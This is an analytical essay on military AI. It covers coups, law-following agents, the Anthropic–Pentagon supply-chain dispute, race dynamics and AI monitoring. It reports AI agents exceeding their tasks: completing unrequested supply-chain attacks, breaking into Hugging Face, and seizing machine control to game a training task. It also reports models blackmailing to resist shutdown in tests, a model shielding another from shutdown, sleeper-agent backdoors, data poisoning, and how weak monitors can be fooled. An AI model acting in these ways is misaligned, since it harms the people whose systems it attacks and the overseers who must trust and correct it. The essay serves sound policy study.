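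In September the institute reported on an early version of GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that the victim will later install. Nobody had requested these attacks, and their targets were outside Astra's task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol completed such attacks in 6.3% of runs. The runs were simulated, so neither model harmed anyone.

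The increase could mean that more capable models are more inclined to break the rules, or that they are better at breaking them. If both models tried the attack in 40% of runs, and Sol succeeded in about one attempt in six and Astra in nearly three out of four, the results would match those the institute reported. Publishing the number of attempts alongside the number of successes would help to settle which explanation is right. An operator would have reason to worry in either case, because the damage comes from attacks that succeed.

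By November, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) had described the year's incidents as the first real cases of "bounded Loss of Control", meaning events that could cause great damage but that people can still contain. The label seems a little too strong for incidents whose known damage was stolen data and servers that had to be rebuilt, though the agents that attacked Hugging Face had enough access to do more.

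Their stronger point is that companies will have to rely on AI monitors to notice the next case, and those monitors might share the faults of the agents they watch. Automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that those 50 are around 0.0001% of everything the agents do, or less. More human reviewers would help, but nobody could read it all.

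### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published the prospectus for its planned sale of shares on 26 October. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes its warning that models could "resist shutdown" and even resort to blackmail to stay in operation. In an earlier draft, described in Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, the company also admitted that models' awareness of being tested puts "a significant limitation" on its ability to judge how safe they are.

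Some headlines made this warning sound like an admission of current behavior. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* explains that the warning concerns future systems and that Anthropic does not claim Claude behaves this way now. The risk isn't purely imaginary, though, because earlier Claude models did resort to blackmail in a test Anthropic staged.

A prospectus is poor evidence of how likely a danger is, because companies list every one they can think of to protect themselves from lawsuits. But Anthropic's list is unusually long, filling 93 of 335 pages, while SpaceX's took up 38 of more than 250, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, still thinks the company plays the danger down and treats misalignment mostly as an ordinary business problem.

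### A faulty test or a bad tendency?

People who find the incidents less alarming blame the tests. OpenAI gave very persistent agents impossible tasks, a lot of time and a shared server, with the usual safeguards off. The impossible tasks clearly mattered, since the 198 tasks that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's tests made up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, told reporters that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). He thought it was exploring, fairly cautiously, what it could do.

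OpenAI's later experiments also support this view. When the company repeated the tests with the instructions and software it gives to customers, its models were more than 100 times less likely to break into systems outside their task. These figures are preliminary and come from the company with the most to gain from them, but an effect that large is unlikely to be entirely measurement error. The rates in the July tests are therefore very weak evidence of how often a customer's agent would do this.

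A hundredfold reduction may still not be enough for an organisation that uses many agents. Suppose that one agent in 20 would break out without safeguards when faced with an impossible task, and one in 2,000 would do so with safeguards. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time in August. If all of them faced such a task with safeguards in place, about 15 would break out. In July, just one agent started a message board that hundreds of others joined.

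The other explanation is that training had given the models a bad tendency, which the tests brought out. OpenAI's own review supports this. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a specific timestamp on a practice website, but the page offered no way to set the time. The agent searched its surroundings, gave itself full control of the machine and used that control to change the time. The training rewarded it for this. During a training run that helped produce the main model in the attack, agents probed systems outside their tasks at an increasing rate. OpenAI describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks.

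The researchers' readers had a similar argument. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last. A reader replied that the explanation might be simpler, since a system that tries very hard to finish a task may find it useful to hide information and influence its examiner.

The reader is probably right that faulty tasks led the agents to look for another way to pass, but the warning could still be right. Faulty tasks don't explain why so many agents carried on after recognising that the attack was wrong, and a better sandbox wouldn't change that tendency. If models stay this over-eager as they get better at breaking into systems, they will do more damage.

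Armed forces will also give agents many impossible tasks. A commander might order an agent to keep intruders out of a network without disconnecting any of its users, when the intruders are using a real officer's account. A good human subordinate would report that the order couldn't be carried out. ExploitGym gave no points for such a report, since an agent could pass only by producing the flag. Before relying on an agent, a cyber unit could include some impossible orders in its training and reward the agent for reporting them. The unit could then test the agent on new impossible orders, with a shared server within reach, and see what it does.

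## Could an obedient system be turned against the order it serves?

Obedience protects a government only while the right people give the orders. The agents that attacked Hugging Face went beyond their instructions, but a system that always follows instructions could do more harm if a usurper or an enemy controlled it. No one seems to have carried out a coup with AI. The case for worrying about this rests mainly on past coups and repression, which often failed because too few people would cooperate.

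### The soldiers who would not attack

On 19 August 1991, a group of senior Soviet officials tried to end President Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms by confining him to his holiday home and declaring a state of emergency. They included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, the security service, so they formally commanded nearly all the country's armed men. Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, then a Soviet republic, opposed them from the Russian parliament building in Moscow. Tens of thousands of people gathered outside to protect it.

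The plotters planned to storm the parliament building in the early hours of 21 August. Officers of Alpha, a KGB special forces unit, refused to take part, and several generals stalled. Participants later disagreed about who refused first and whether anyone gave a final order, but the attack never came, and the defence minister withdrew his troops that day. Some of the men didn't want to kill civilians. Others probably expected the plot to fail and didn't want to be on the losing side, and their reluctance protected the parliament too.

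Soldiers don't always refuse such orders. In October 1993 Yeltsin was himself in conflict with parliament and ordered the army to attack the same building. Pavel Grachev, one of the generals who had stalled in 1991, was now defence minister. He reportedly wanted the order in writing, but his tanks shelled the building. By the official count, nearly 150 people died in the fighting in Moscow. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square, and they went in without him.

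Human refusal is an unreliable safeguard, but it makes a coup much riskier because its leader can't be sure who will refuse. Suppose he needs 20 commanders, and each has a 10% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, there is only about a 12% chance that all 20 will obey. If he replaces 17 of them with machines that never refuse, the chance rises to about 73%.

The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that soldiers in a coup mostly try to join the side they expect to win. They therefore watch one another, and one early refusal can spread. Replacing soldiers with machines leaves fewer people who could be the first to refuse.

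### Replacing the people who might refuse

In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could let a small group seize power without this cooperation. They mean systems that match or surpass the best human experts at work such as military planning, weapons design and hacking. The group's leader might be a head of state, a general or the head of an AI company.

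A leader could openly build systems loyal to him alone. Soldiers learn to obey the chain of command, but many also swear loyalty to a constitution, and they know that a court may punish them for obeying an unlawful order. A developer, however, could train a drone's software to obey one person unconditionally.

Someone who helps train a model might also make it secretly loyal to him while it behaves normally in tests. If engineers used that model to help build its successors, it might pass the loyalty on, and an army could buy the result without knowing. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) showed that a model can keep a hidden behaviour through training meant to make it safe. The researchers trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024, and standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Writing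 bad code in a particular year is much simpler than serving a particular person, so the experiment supports only part of this scenario.

Davidson and his co-authors also worry about exclusive access to strong capabilities. If a few people at an AI company had a model far better at hacking and planning than anyone else's, they might disable their opponents' communications before anyone could organise against them. The obvious remedy is to give several institutions access to the strongest systems, but this conflicts with restricting access for safety. A developer who keeps a dangerous hacking model away from criminals also leaves its power with a few people.

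Current AI systems are a long way from replacing an army. Most of the Pentagon's AI users do office work, and people still have to fuel, arm and repair drones. A leader building a force loyal only to himself would need money and engineers for years, and legislators or journalists might well notice.

Surveillance could stop depending on people much sooner. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 full-time staff and more than 170,000 informants to watch a country of about 16 million. Many of them spent their time reading letters, listening to telephone calls and writing reports. Language models can already do a lot of this cheaply, without staff who might get tired of it or warn a neighbour. A government could use these models to find and intimidate its opponents without staging a coup.

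### Tampering by an enemy

A foreign enemy could also subvert a system by tampering with its data or software. For example, a contractor might train a target-recognition program on photographs from public websites. An enemy who knew this could post thousands of misleading photographs, so that the program learned to ignore tanks with a certain pattern of paint. The program would seem to the army to work until the enemy painted its tanks with that pattern.

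Such tampering may not take much data. Souly and colleagues (2025) added a hidden trigger to the training data of language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 documents were enough for every size of model, even though the larger ones learned from far more text. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, though even that could be harmful in a battle. Making a model subtly betray its users would probably be harder.

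An enemy might instead alter the software around a model, or the map and sensor data it receives. The model would still work properly, but on false information, so tests of the model alone would miss the problem. Armed forces can reduce the danger by recording where their data came from, testing every update before installing it, and comparing the model's results with those of a system from a different supplier.

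These measures work only if somebody decides which suppliers to trust. The United States has laws that let its defence department exclude a supplier as a supply-chain risk. Congress passed one of them in 2010 because it feared sabotage through a globalised computer industry. In 2026 the department used two of these laws against Anthropic, an American company, in a dispute that was partly about who may set limits on an AI system.

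### Obedience or judgement

The guardianship dilemma applies here too, because a system that never refuses orders will serve a usurper, while one that can refuse has to judge its commanders. When the guard is a machine, its designers have to decide beforehand how much judgement it will have.

Letting a military system refuse orders has a downside even in a country that never has a coup. If the system receives a million lawful orders a year and wrongly refuses one in 10,000, it will refuse 100 lawful orders a year. In a war, soldiers waiting for help could die because of some of those refusals.

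A short list of forbidden acts would avoid most of these mistakes. For example, designers could make a police drone refuse any order to keep legislators out of their building. Such orders are so rare that the rule would almost never interfere with ordinary work. If there were a good reason for one, such as a bomb in the building, police officers could keep people out themselves. When a machine refuses an order, the decision returns to people, who can refuse too, as the Alpha officers did.

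The system should also refuse an unlawful order without fighting back. A drone that lands and reports the order leaves its operators in control. One that disables an operator's radio because it classifies him as a usurper is much more dangerous, since it may be wrong. Designers can let the system refuse other orders but require it always to accept an order to stop. A usurper could still switch the system off, but he would lose its help.

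He might also have engineers remove the refusals. FitzGerald and colleagues did this to a military model, for quite different reasons, with fairly simple changes to its internal workings. Built-in refusal would therefore only delay a usurper who controlled the software. But he would need to find willing engineers, and anyone he asked could say no or tell someone. Even a short delay could matter, because a legislature might need only a few hours to act.

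### Agents that follow the law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design AI agents to obey human laws. Such an agent would normally serve its user loyally but would refuse to break important laws for them. The proposal concerns agents that can do computer work as competently as human experts, and that could therefore replace the willing accomplices some crimes now require. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that before governments entrust agents with public power, they should verify that the agents will obey the law even when officials tell them to break it.

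The proposal is more democratic than training a model to follow its developer's morals, because elected legislators can change the law, while an AI company's staff are unelected. A general who dislikes a refusal could also ask a court whether the system had applied the law correctly.

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, doubts that developers can make the obedience last. A model might follow the law during testing and stop when people watch it less closely. This is a reasonable worry because models in earlier tests guessed that they were being watched. Even a sincere law-following agent also needs to know what the law is, and people often disagree about that most in important cases.

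In a recent example from South Korea, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law late on 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly. Commanders later testified that he had ordered them to drag out the members, but many soldiers moved slowly or held back. A few hours after the declaration, 190 members voted unanimously to end martial law. The constitution requires a president to comply with such a vote.

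A law-following agent would have had a clear answer after the vote, but before it the agent would have had to judge whether the declaration was valid while the president said it was. It might have helped prevent the vote that would have settled the question. A specific rule against keeping members out would have worked better here than a general instruction to follow the law.

An agent could instead defer to the government's lawyers, but they work for the people whose orders are in question. In 2002 lawyers in the US Justice Department approved interrogation methods that included waterboarding, which simulates drowning. The department withdrew the main memo in 2004. An agent that accepted the department's opinions would have treated those methods as lawful for almost two years.

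Courts are more independent but usually slow, and sometimes the army ignores them. In September 1993, Russia's Constitutional Court ruled within hours that Yeltsin's decree dissolving the parliament was unconstitutional, but two weeks later army tanks shelled the parliament building anyway. An AI-controlled tank designed to follow the law might have refused to fire, although Yeltsin's supporters would have argued that the parliament's armed followers had also broken the law by attacking a television centre.

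The most practical arrangement is probably for agents to refuse clear violations and, in doubtful cases, to pause until a second institution approves the order. Designers would have to choose that institution before the crisis and protect the channel it communicates through. They would also have to exempt decisions that can't wait, such as whether to shoot down an incoming missile, from the pause.

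Law-following agents would also do nothing about harmful acts that the law allows. US agencies can buy some personal data, such as location records from phones, without a warrant. A law written when people had to search those records by hand may give little protection against a model that can combine millions of them. Anthropic wanted a limit beyond what the law required partly for this reason.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

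US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The company's terms for military work always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but permitted much else, including offensive cyber operations. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives a detailed history of what followed. Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in the order, but she separates the undisputed facts from her conclusions.

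In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's chatbot portal. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, and that AI made surveillance possible on a scale existing law had not anticipated. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

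On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats the company as a danger and the other treats it as essential.

Amodei refused. On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving departments such as defence six months to phase them out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the department's risk assessment, emailed Amodei that the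 two sides were "very close" to a contract.

The government mainly argued that elected authorities should decide how the armed forces use AI. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the argument more calmly for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's policies. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he does not accept that a supplier of essential software should keep control over lawful military uses.

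This is a serious argument even for people who like Anthropic's two restrictions. Voters can remove a president but not Amodei, and another company might one day use the same power to forbid the defence of an ally. The norm that civilians have the right to be wrong would mean little if it applied to generals but not to software companies. The Pentagon also denied wanting to do what Anthropic feared. Its spokesman, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement.

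But Anthropic's restrictions were contract terms, which are much weaker than a veto. The company could not see how the military used Claude or switch it off. Michael stated that Anthropic's leaders had wanted the department to call them in real time for permission to make an exception. That would be unworkable during an attack, but Judge Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. The department could also buy from another supplier, as Amodei had suggested.

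The weak restrictions would also have given little protection against a usurper, since breaching a contract would hardly deter one. Allowing "all lawful uses" also gives little protection if the person who wants to misuse the system decides what is lawful. Congress is an elected authority too, and it could write limits that bind every supplier and every president. That would meet the government's objection to rule by vendors, and the decision would not be left to one office.

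### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in California and Washington, D.C., because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains how the company won one case and lost the other.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal trial court, Judge Lin | Federal appeals court, three judges |
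| Ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law behind the designation | Defence procurement law that Congress first passed in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Result | Unlawful | Lawful, by two votes to one |
| Main reason | The government was punishing Anthropic's speech, and the company did not fit the law's definition | The department could reasonably fear restrictions in Claude, whatever Anthropic's motives |

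Judge Lin also ruled against Hegseth's order to contractors and against the agencies that had carried out Trump's ban. By then, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude after delivery. It argued instead that Anthropic might supply a sabotaged update, and said it could no longer trust the company after the company's criticism in the press. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people can't fully inspect.

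The appeals court in Washington gave less weight to trust or motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the question depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that the Pentagon could reasonably fear it would do so again to block work the Pentagon considered authorised. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, she thought a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not the kind of risk the law covered.

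The majority has a point about reliability. Software that refuses to help a soldier during an attack can harm him even if the supplier meant well. But nearly every developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the same reasoning could apply to any of them. If a refusal makes a supplier a security risk, suppliers have a strong reason to provide the military with models that never refuse, and a usurper would want exactly that kind of model.

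Seventeen former security officials raised a similar concern in October, when they asked the full appeals court to reconsider. They argued that developers can't promise to build safe products if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

Anthropic requested the rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed it on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because the court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems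 and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. Other federal agencies can still use Claude.

The department still used Claude in the war with Iran, which began the day after Hegseth's announcement. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that the department no longer used Claude for "war activities". Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) also quotes his complaint that Anthropic forbids battlefield management and weapons development. The restrictions he describes are much broader than the two in Judge Lin's account.

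The rulings also suggest that agents meant to follow the law may struggle to tell what it requires. Both courts had months to read the arguments and still reached different conclusions about closely related designations, while an agent in a crisis might have only seconds to decide.

### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI kept its Pentagon work while announcing limits very similar to Anthropic's. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the principles the company published on 8 July. OpenAI's defence contracts rule out using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems, or "high-stakes automated decisions". The third limit goes beyond Anthropic's two, at least on paper. OpenAI also supports legislation on the riskiest military uses and describes its role as helping to inform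 decisions rather than making them alone.

If such limits in themselves made a supplier dangerous, the Pentagon should have objected to OpenAI's as well. The difference in treatment gives some support to Judge Lin's view that the government was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. But contracts with similar wording can still differ in substance. OpenAI may have accepted the department's judgement about what counts as surveillance, or about how much human involvement stops a weapon from being autonomous. In a memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the safeguards OpenAI had reportedly agreed as "safety theater", though he was not neutral, since he was writing about a rival within hours of losing the Pentagon's business.

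Neither company's promise is much of a safeguard unless someone outside the chain of command can check whether it is kept. Citizens would learn more from a short public statement of who decides whether a use breaks the limits, and what happens if it does, than from another list of forbidden uses.

### Does the fear of revolt excuse the commanders?

Some critics think that talk of machines turning on their makers distracts from the people who command the machines. Filler makes this argument to military officers in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*. He thinks the greater danger is that commanders will use AI as an excuse to give up their own judgement, and he calls this use of AI a "moral car wash". For example, an officer who approves a strike because a program gave it a high score may feel that the program made the decision.

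He compares the officer to a ship's captain. If the crew negligently causes a collision while she is asleep in her cabin, the navy still holds her responsible, because she was in command. Likewise, a commander who delegates work to a machine remains responsible for setting its limits and understanding what it can do. Filler doesn't want armies to avoid AI, and he thinks a commander may also be to blame for choosing a more predictable human process when a tightly constrained but less proven AI system could reasonably be expected to spare civilians.

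This fits much of the evidence so far. At Minab, people relied on software for a check it wasn't making, and no machine rebelled. A government that blamed the machine would excuse the people who cut the teams that might have caught the mistake. The critics are also right that too much fear of revolt could make capture worse by encouraging designers to aim for perfect obedience.

But holding people responsible mostly affects those who expect to answer for what they do. The leader of a coup expects to control the courts if he wins, so the threat of punishment deters him only if he thinks he may lose. Holding commanders responsible also doesn't stop an agent that acts without orders. OpenAI was responsible for its agents in July, and they still broke into Hugging Face.

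Capture and revolt can also both happen because too few people are in a position to notice and stop what a system is doing. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* argues that someone who used AI to seize power would make it easy for misaligned systems to take power themselves, because he would have to trust the AI with the takeover and couldn't easily use people to control it at the same time. This is speculative, but the reasoning is sound. Removing everyone who might refuse his orders would also leave no one to warn him that the AI had stopped obeying him.

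Several remedies work against both a person who misuses an AI system and a system that pursues its own goals. A search for hidden loyalties might also find a goal that no one intended, because in both cases the model is concealing what it will do. Requiring two people from different institutions to approve the most dangerous commands would hinder both a human usurper and an AI agent with stolen credentials. Records of every order and action would help investigators tell whether the person or the AI was responsible.

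A commander who seizes power may also control the people who read those records. At least one copy should therefore go straight to an institution he can't dismiss, such as the legislature's auditors, and that institution should practise raising the alarm.

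## Is it right to build a dangerous system because an enemy will?

Armed forces could avoid most of these dangers by not building powerful AI systems. The usual reply is that an enemy will build them anyway. This can be a good reason to build something dangerous, but it depends on facts that may change during the work.

The argument has three premises:

- A hostile power will build the system.
- Facing that power without such a system is worse than having a risky one.
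- Our version will be safer than theirs.

A country's own system has to be safe enough to be worth having, which is a higher standard than being safer than the enemy's. Building it doesn't make the enemy's system disappear, so its risk is added to whatever risk remains from the enemy's.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival will build a powerful military AI. If the rival does, it would have a 20% chance of conquering the country if the country had no such AI, but only a 5% chance if the country had its own. The country's own AI has a 4% chance of causing a disaster as bad as conquest. The table shows the total risk and how it changes if one of these invented figures changes.

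| | Risk without its own system | Risk with its own system |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 10% | 6.5% |
| The rival is only 15% likely to build one | 3% | 4.8% |
| Haste doubles the risk from the country's own system | 10% | 10.5% |

Building the system makes the country safer under the original figures, but not if the rival is unlikely to build one or if haste makes the country's own system more dangerous. The figures also leave out people in neutral countries, who could suffer from a disaster but get none of the protection, so a government that counts only its own citizens will accept too much risk.

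### Who makes the argument

Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, tells American military readers that the "Free World" must win the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI far more capable than people. He thinks a country without AGI could not stop an enemy who used it for evil. But the article opens with a scenario in which America builds AGI first and still loses. The American AGI persuades the country's leaders that only it can stop a Chinese AGI, and they give it control of all their defences. The Chinese AGI attacks within 12 hours, and the two destroy each other along with nearly all advanced technology.

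Zweibelson recognises that the winner of the race would still face grave risks. His scenario suggests that the decisive mistake could be giving the system control of the defences, which is a separate decision from building the system.

Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, made a similar case in a 2023 *New York Times* essay, *Our Oppenheimer Moment*. He argued that America's adversaries would not stop for "theatrical debates" about military AI, and that Americans should not avoid building "sharp tools for fear they may be turned against us". He also wanted guardrails. Palantir sells military AI, so his argument should be checked, but his financial interest doesn't make it wrong.

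AI companies tend to emphasise that careful developers should lead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that not building AI "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers", but in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he also calls building it too fast reckless. His follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), argues that the size of the risk depends heavily on developers' choices.

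The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's racing encourages its competitors to hurry. He also points out that a company can set a good example from second place, which Amodei admits. This is a good objection to the claim that a careful company has to lead, though a company that falls far behind would probably have less influence.

### The German bomb

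The United States began its atomic bomb project largely because it feared that Germany would build a bomb first. The fear was reasonable, because German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, and Germany had excellent physicists and access to uranium. A government that waited for proof of a German bomb might not have had it until one destroyed a city.

But in 1942 the German army decided that a bomb was unlikely to affect the war and gave up control of the research, which continued on a small scale. The Allies didn't know this and expanded their own project enormously.

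In November 1944, an American intelligence mission called Alsos found the papers of a leading German physicist, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, concluded that Germany was not close to having a bomb. The Germans had not yet built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction, which the Americans had done two years earlier. Goudsmit later recalled telling an officer that the United States would no longer need to use its own bomb. He recalled the officer replying that if the United States had such a weapon, it would use it.

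Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the British team at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, because he feared a German bomb. According to his *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), the team's leader, James Chadwick, told him late in 1944 that the Germans had abandoned their project. Rotblat asked to go home and left on Christmas Eve. He had already been shocked when General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, remarked over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets.

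Most of his colleagues stayed. Rotblat thought many were simply curious to see whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, or feared for their careers. He thought most of the scientists were content to let other people decide how to use their work. Many probably didn't know what he knew, because the intelligence was secret and he had promised not to discuss his reasons for leaving.

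The hope of ending the war with Japan was a serious reason to continue the Manhattan Project, but it was not the reason the project began. Japan had no realistic chance of building a bomb before the war ended. Someone should therefore have had to argue openly for the new purpose and weigh its harms and the alternatives. But the project already had money, factories and thousands of workers, and stopping it would have required a decision that nobody with authority wanted to make.

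The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, which defenders of the project can cite as evidence that a hostile power would build one. That bomb was a close copy of the American design, which spies at Los Alamos had passed to the Soviets. They would very probably have built a bomb without the stolen design, but later. A country that builds a weapon because its enemy might do so can therefore also help the enemy get it sooner. This could be even easier with AI, because a thief who copies a model's files has a working system and not only a design.

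The case suggests that governments should treat the claim that an enemy will build the system as an intelligence estimate that needs regular updating. For example, a legislature could fund a dangerous system for two years at a time and require a new estimate of the rival's progress before each renewal. The people who prepare the estimate should not work for the project, because their jobs would depend on what they conclude.

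### How much safety a leader can afford

The claim that careful developers will build a safer system holds only if they can stay careful while competing. In *Racing to the Precipice*, first released in 2013, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman tested that condition with a mathematical game in which teams race to build a very powerful AI.

Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its speed is its capability minus its safety level, and the fastest team wins. The probability that the winner's system causes a disaster for everyone is one minus the winner's safety level, so a team that chooses 0.8 has a 20% chance of causing a disaster if it wins.

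The teams also differ in how much they would mind losing to each other. This *enmity*, *e*, ranges from 0 to 1. Each team values winning without a disaster at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0. A team with no enmity therefore doesn't care who wins, while a team with total enmity thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and both know that the leader is ahead in capability by *L*. The leader chooses a safety of *s*. The other team can overtake only by choosing a safety below *s* − *L*. Its two choices are then worth:

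- letting the leader win: (1 − *e*) × *s*
- overtaking: just under *s* − *L*

The rival lets the leader win if it expects to do at least as well that way as by overtaking. This happens when *s* ≤ *L*/*e*, where *s* is the leader's level of safety, *L* is its lead and *e* is the enmity between the two. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without being overtaken, so it chooses *L*/*e*, up to the maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and total enmity (*e* = 1), it chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% risk of disaster. If enmity is halved, it chooses 0.6, and the risk falls to 40%.

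| Leader's lead | Risk of disaster with total enmity | Risk with enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% |

The leader in this game would prefer perfect safety, but if it chose that, it would lose to a team that takes fewer precautions. So when a hostile competitor is close behind, a developer's good intentions are weak evidence that its system will be safe.

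Armstrong and his co-authors also found that knowing more about capabilities can make a race more dangerous. Suppose two teams are total enemies, and each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and 1. If neither knows even its own capability, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. If both know both capabilities, the average risk rises to about 67%, because a team that knows it is behind has nothing to lose by cutting its precautions.

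The game is too simple for these percentages to serve as forecasts. It treats every precaution as a delay, but some precautions help a team win. A general won't want a drone that attacks his own trucks, even if it arrives first. The winner of the game gets everything, whereas a real country with the second-best AI might still have nuclear weapons and allies. The teams can't sign an agreement, inspect each other or steal the leader's work. Only an unsafe system can cause a disaster in the game, so a safe system that helps a dictator take power counts as a success.

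Total enmity is also an extreme assumption. Most governments would hate to lose a technology race to a rival, but few would think losing as bad as a catastrophe that killed their own people. A leader who says the two are equally bad is accepting a great deal of danger on behalf of people who may disagree.

Still, the game is useful for thinking about policies that affect both the lead and the enmity. Suppose America restricts chip sales to China, and its lead grows from 0.3 to 0.4. If China takes this as an attempt to crush it and enmity rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the level of safety the leader can maintain falls from 0.6 to 0.5. The restrictions would have made a disaster more likely even though they worked as intended. If enmity had risen only to 0.6, they would have made a disaster less likely.

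### Using AI to guard against AI

A related argument is that only AI can protect people from hostile AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued in November 2026 that American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

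The argument for building a dangerous system because an enemy will is partly right. People can't read every command that thousands of hostile agents send, and a model can find flaws in software faster than a human team. But the defender doesn't always need the most powerful system. If a hospital has repaired a flaw in its software, an attacker can't use that flaw, however advanced the attacker's AI is. Repairs, backups and separate networks can reduce the danger without adding another machine that might turn on its makers.

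Some people also want to use AI to guard their own side's AI. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research tested this in *AI Control* (2023). They had GPT-4 write programs and sometimes try to hide sabotage in them, while a weaker model, GPT-3.5, checked them for anything suspicious. People could check only a small share of the programs. The best methods caught most of the sabotage. The researchers chose a weaker guard because it was less likely to be able to plot, though a weaker guard is also easier to fool.

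A second guard adds little protection if it is a copy of the first, because the two may have the same flaws. The experiment in which Gemini protected another model from shutdown suggests that a guard might even help the system it is watching.

An AI guard may need much less power than the AI it watches, so using one doesn't just move the problem to the guard. A monitor that can only read records and alert an officer couldn't launch an attack, even if it failed to detect one. This arrangement works when the officer has time to act. If an attack takes seconds, the guard needs permission to disconnect machines or shut down weapons by itself, and a faulty or captured guard could then disable its own side's defences. The manufacturers in "Watchbird" chose the worst kind of guard when they sent armed hunters after their machines and gave the hunters fewer limits.

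### Amodei's call to slow down

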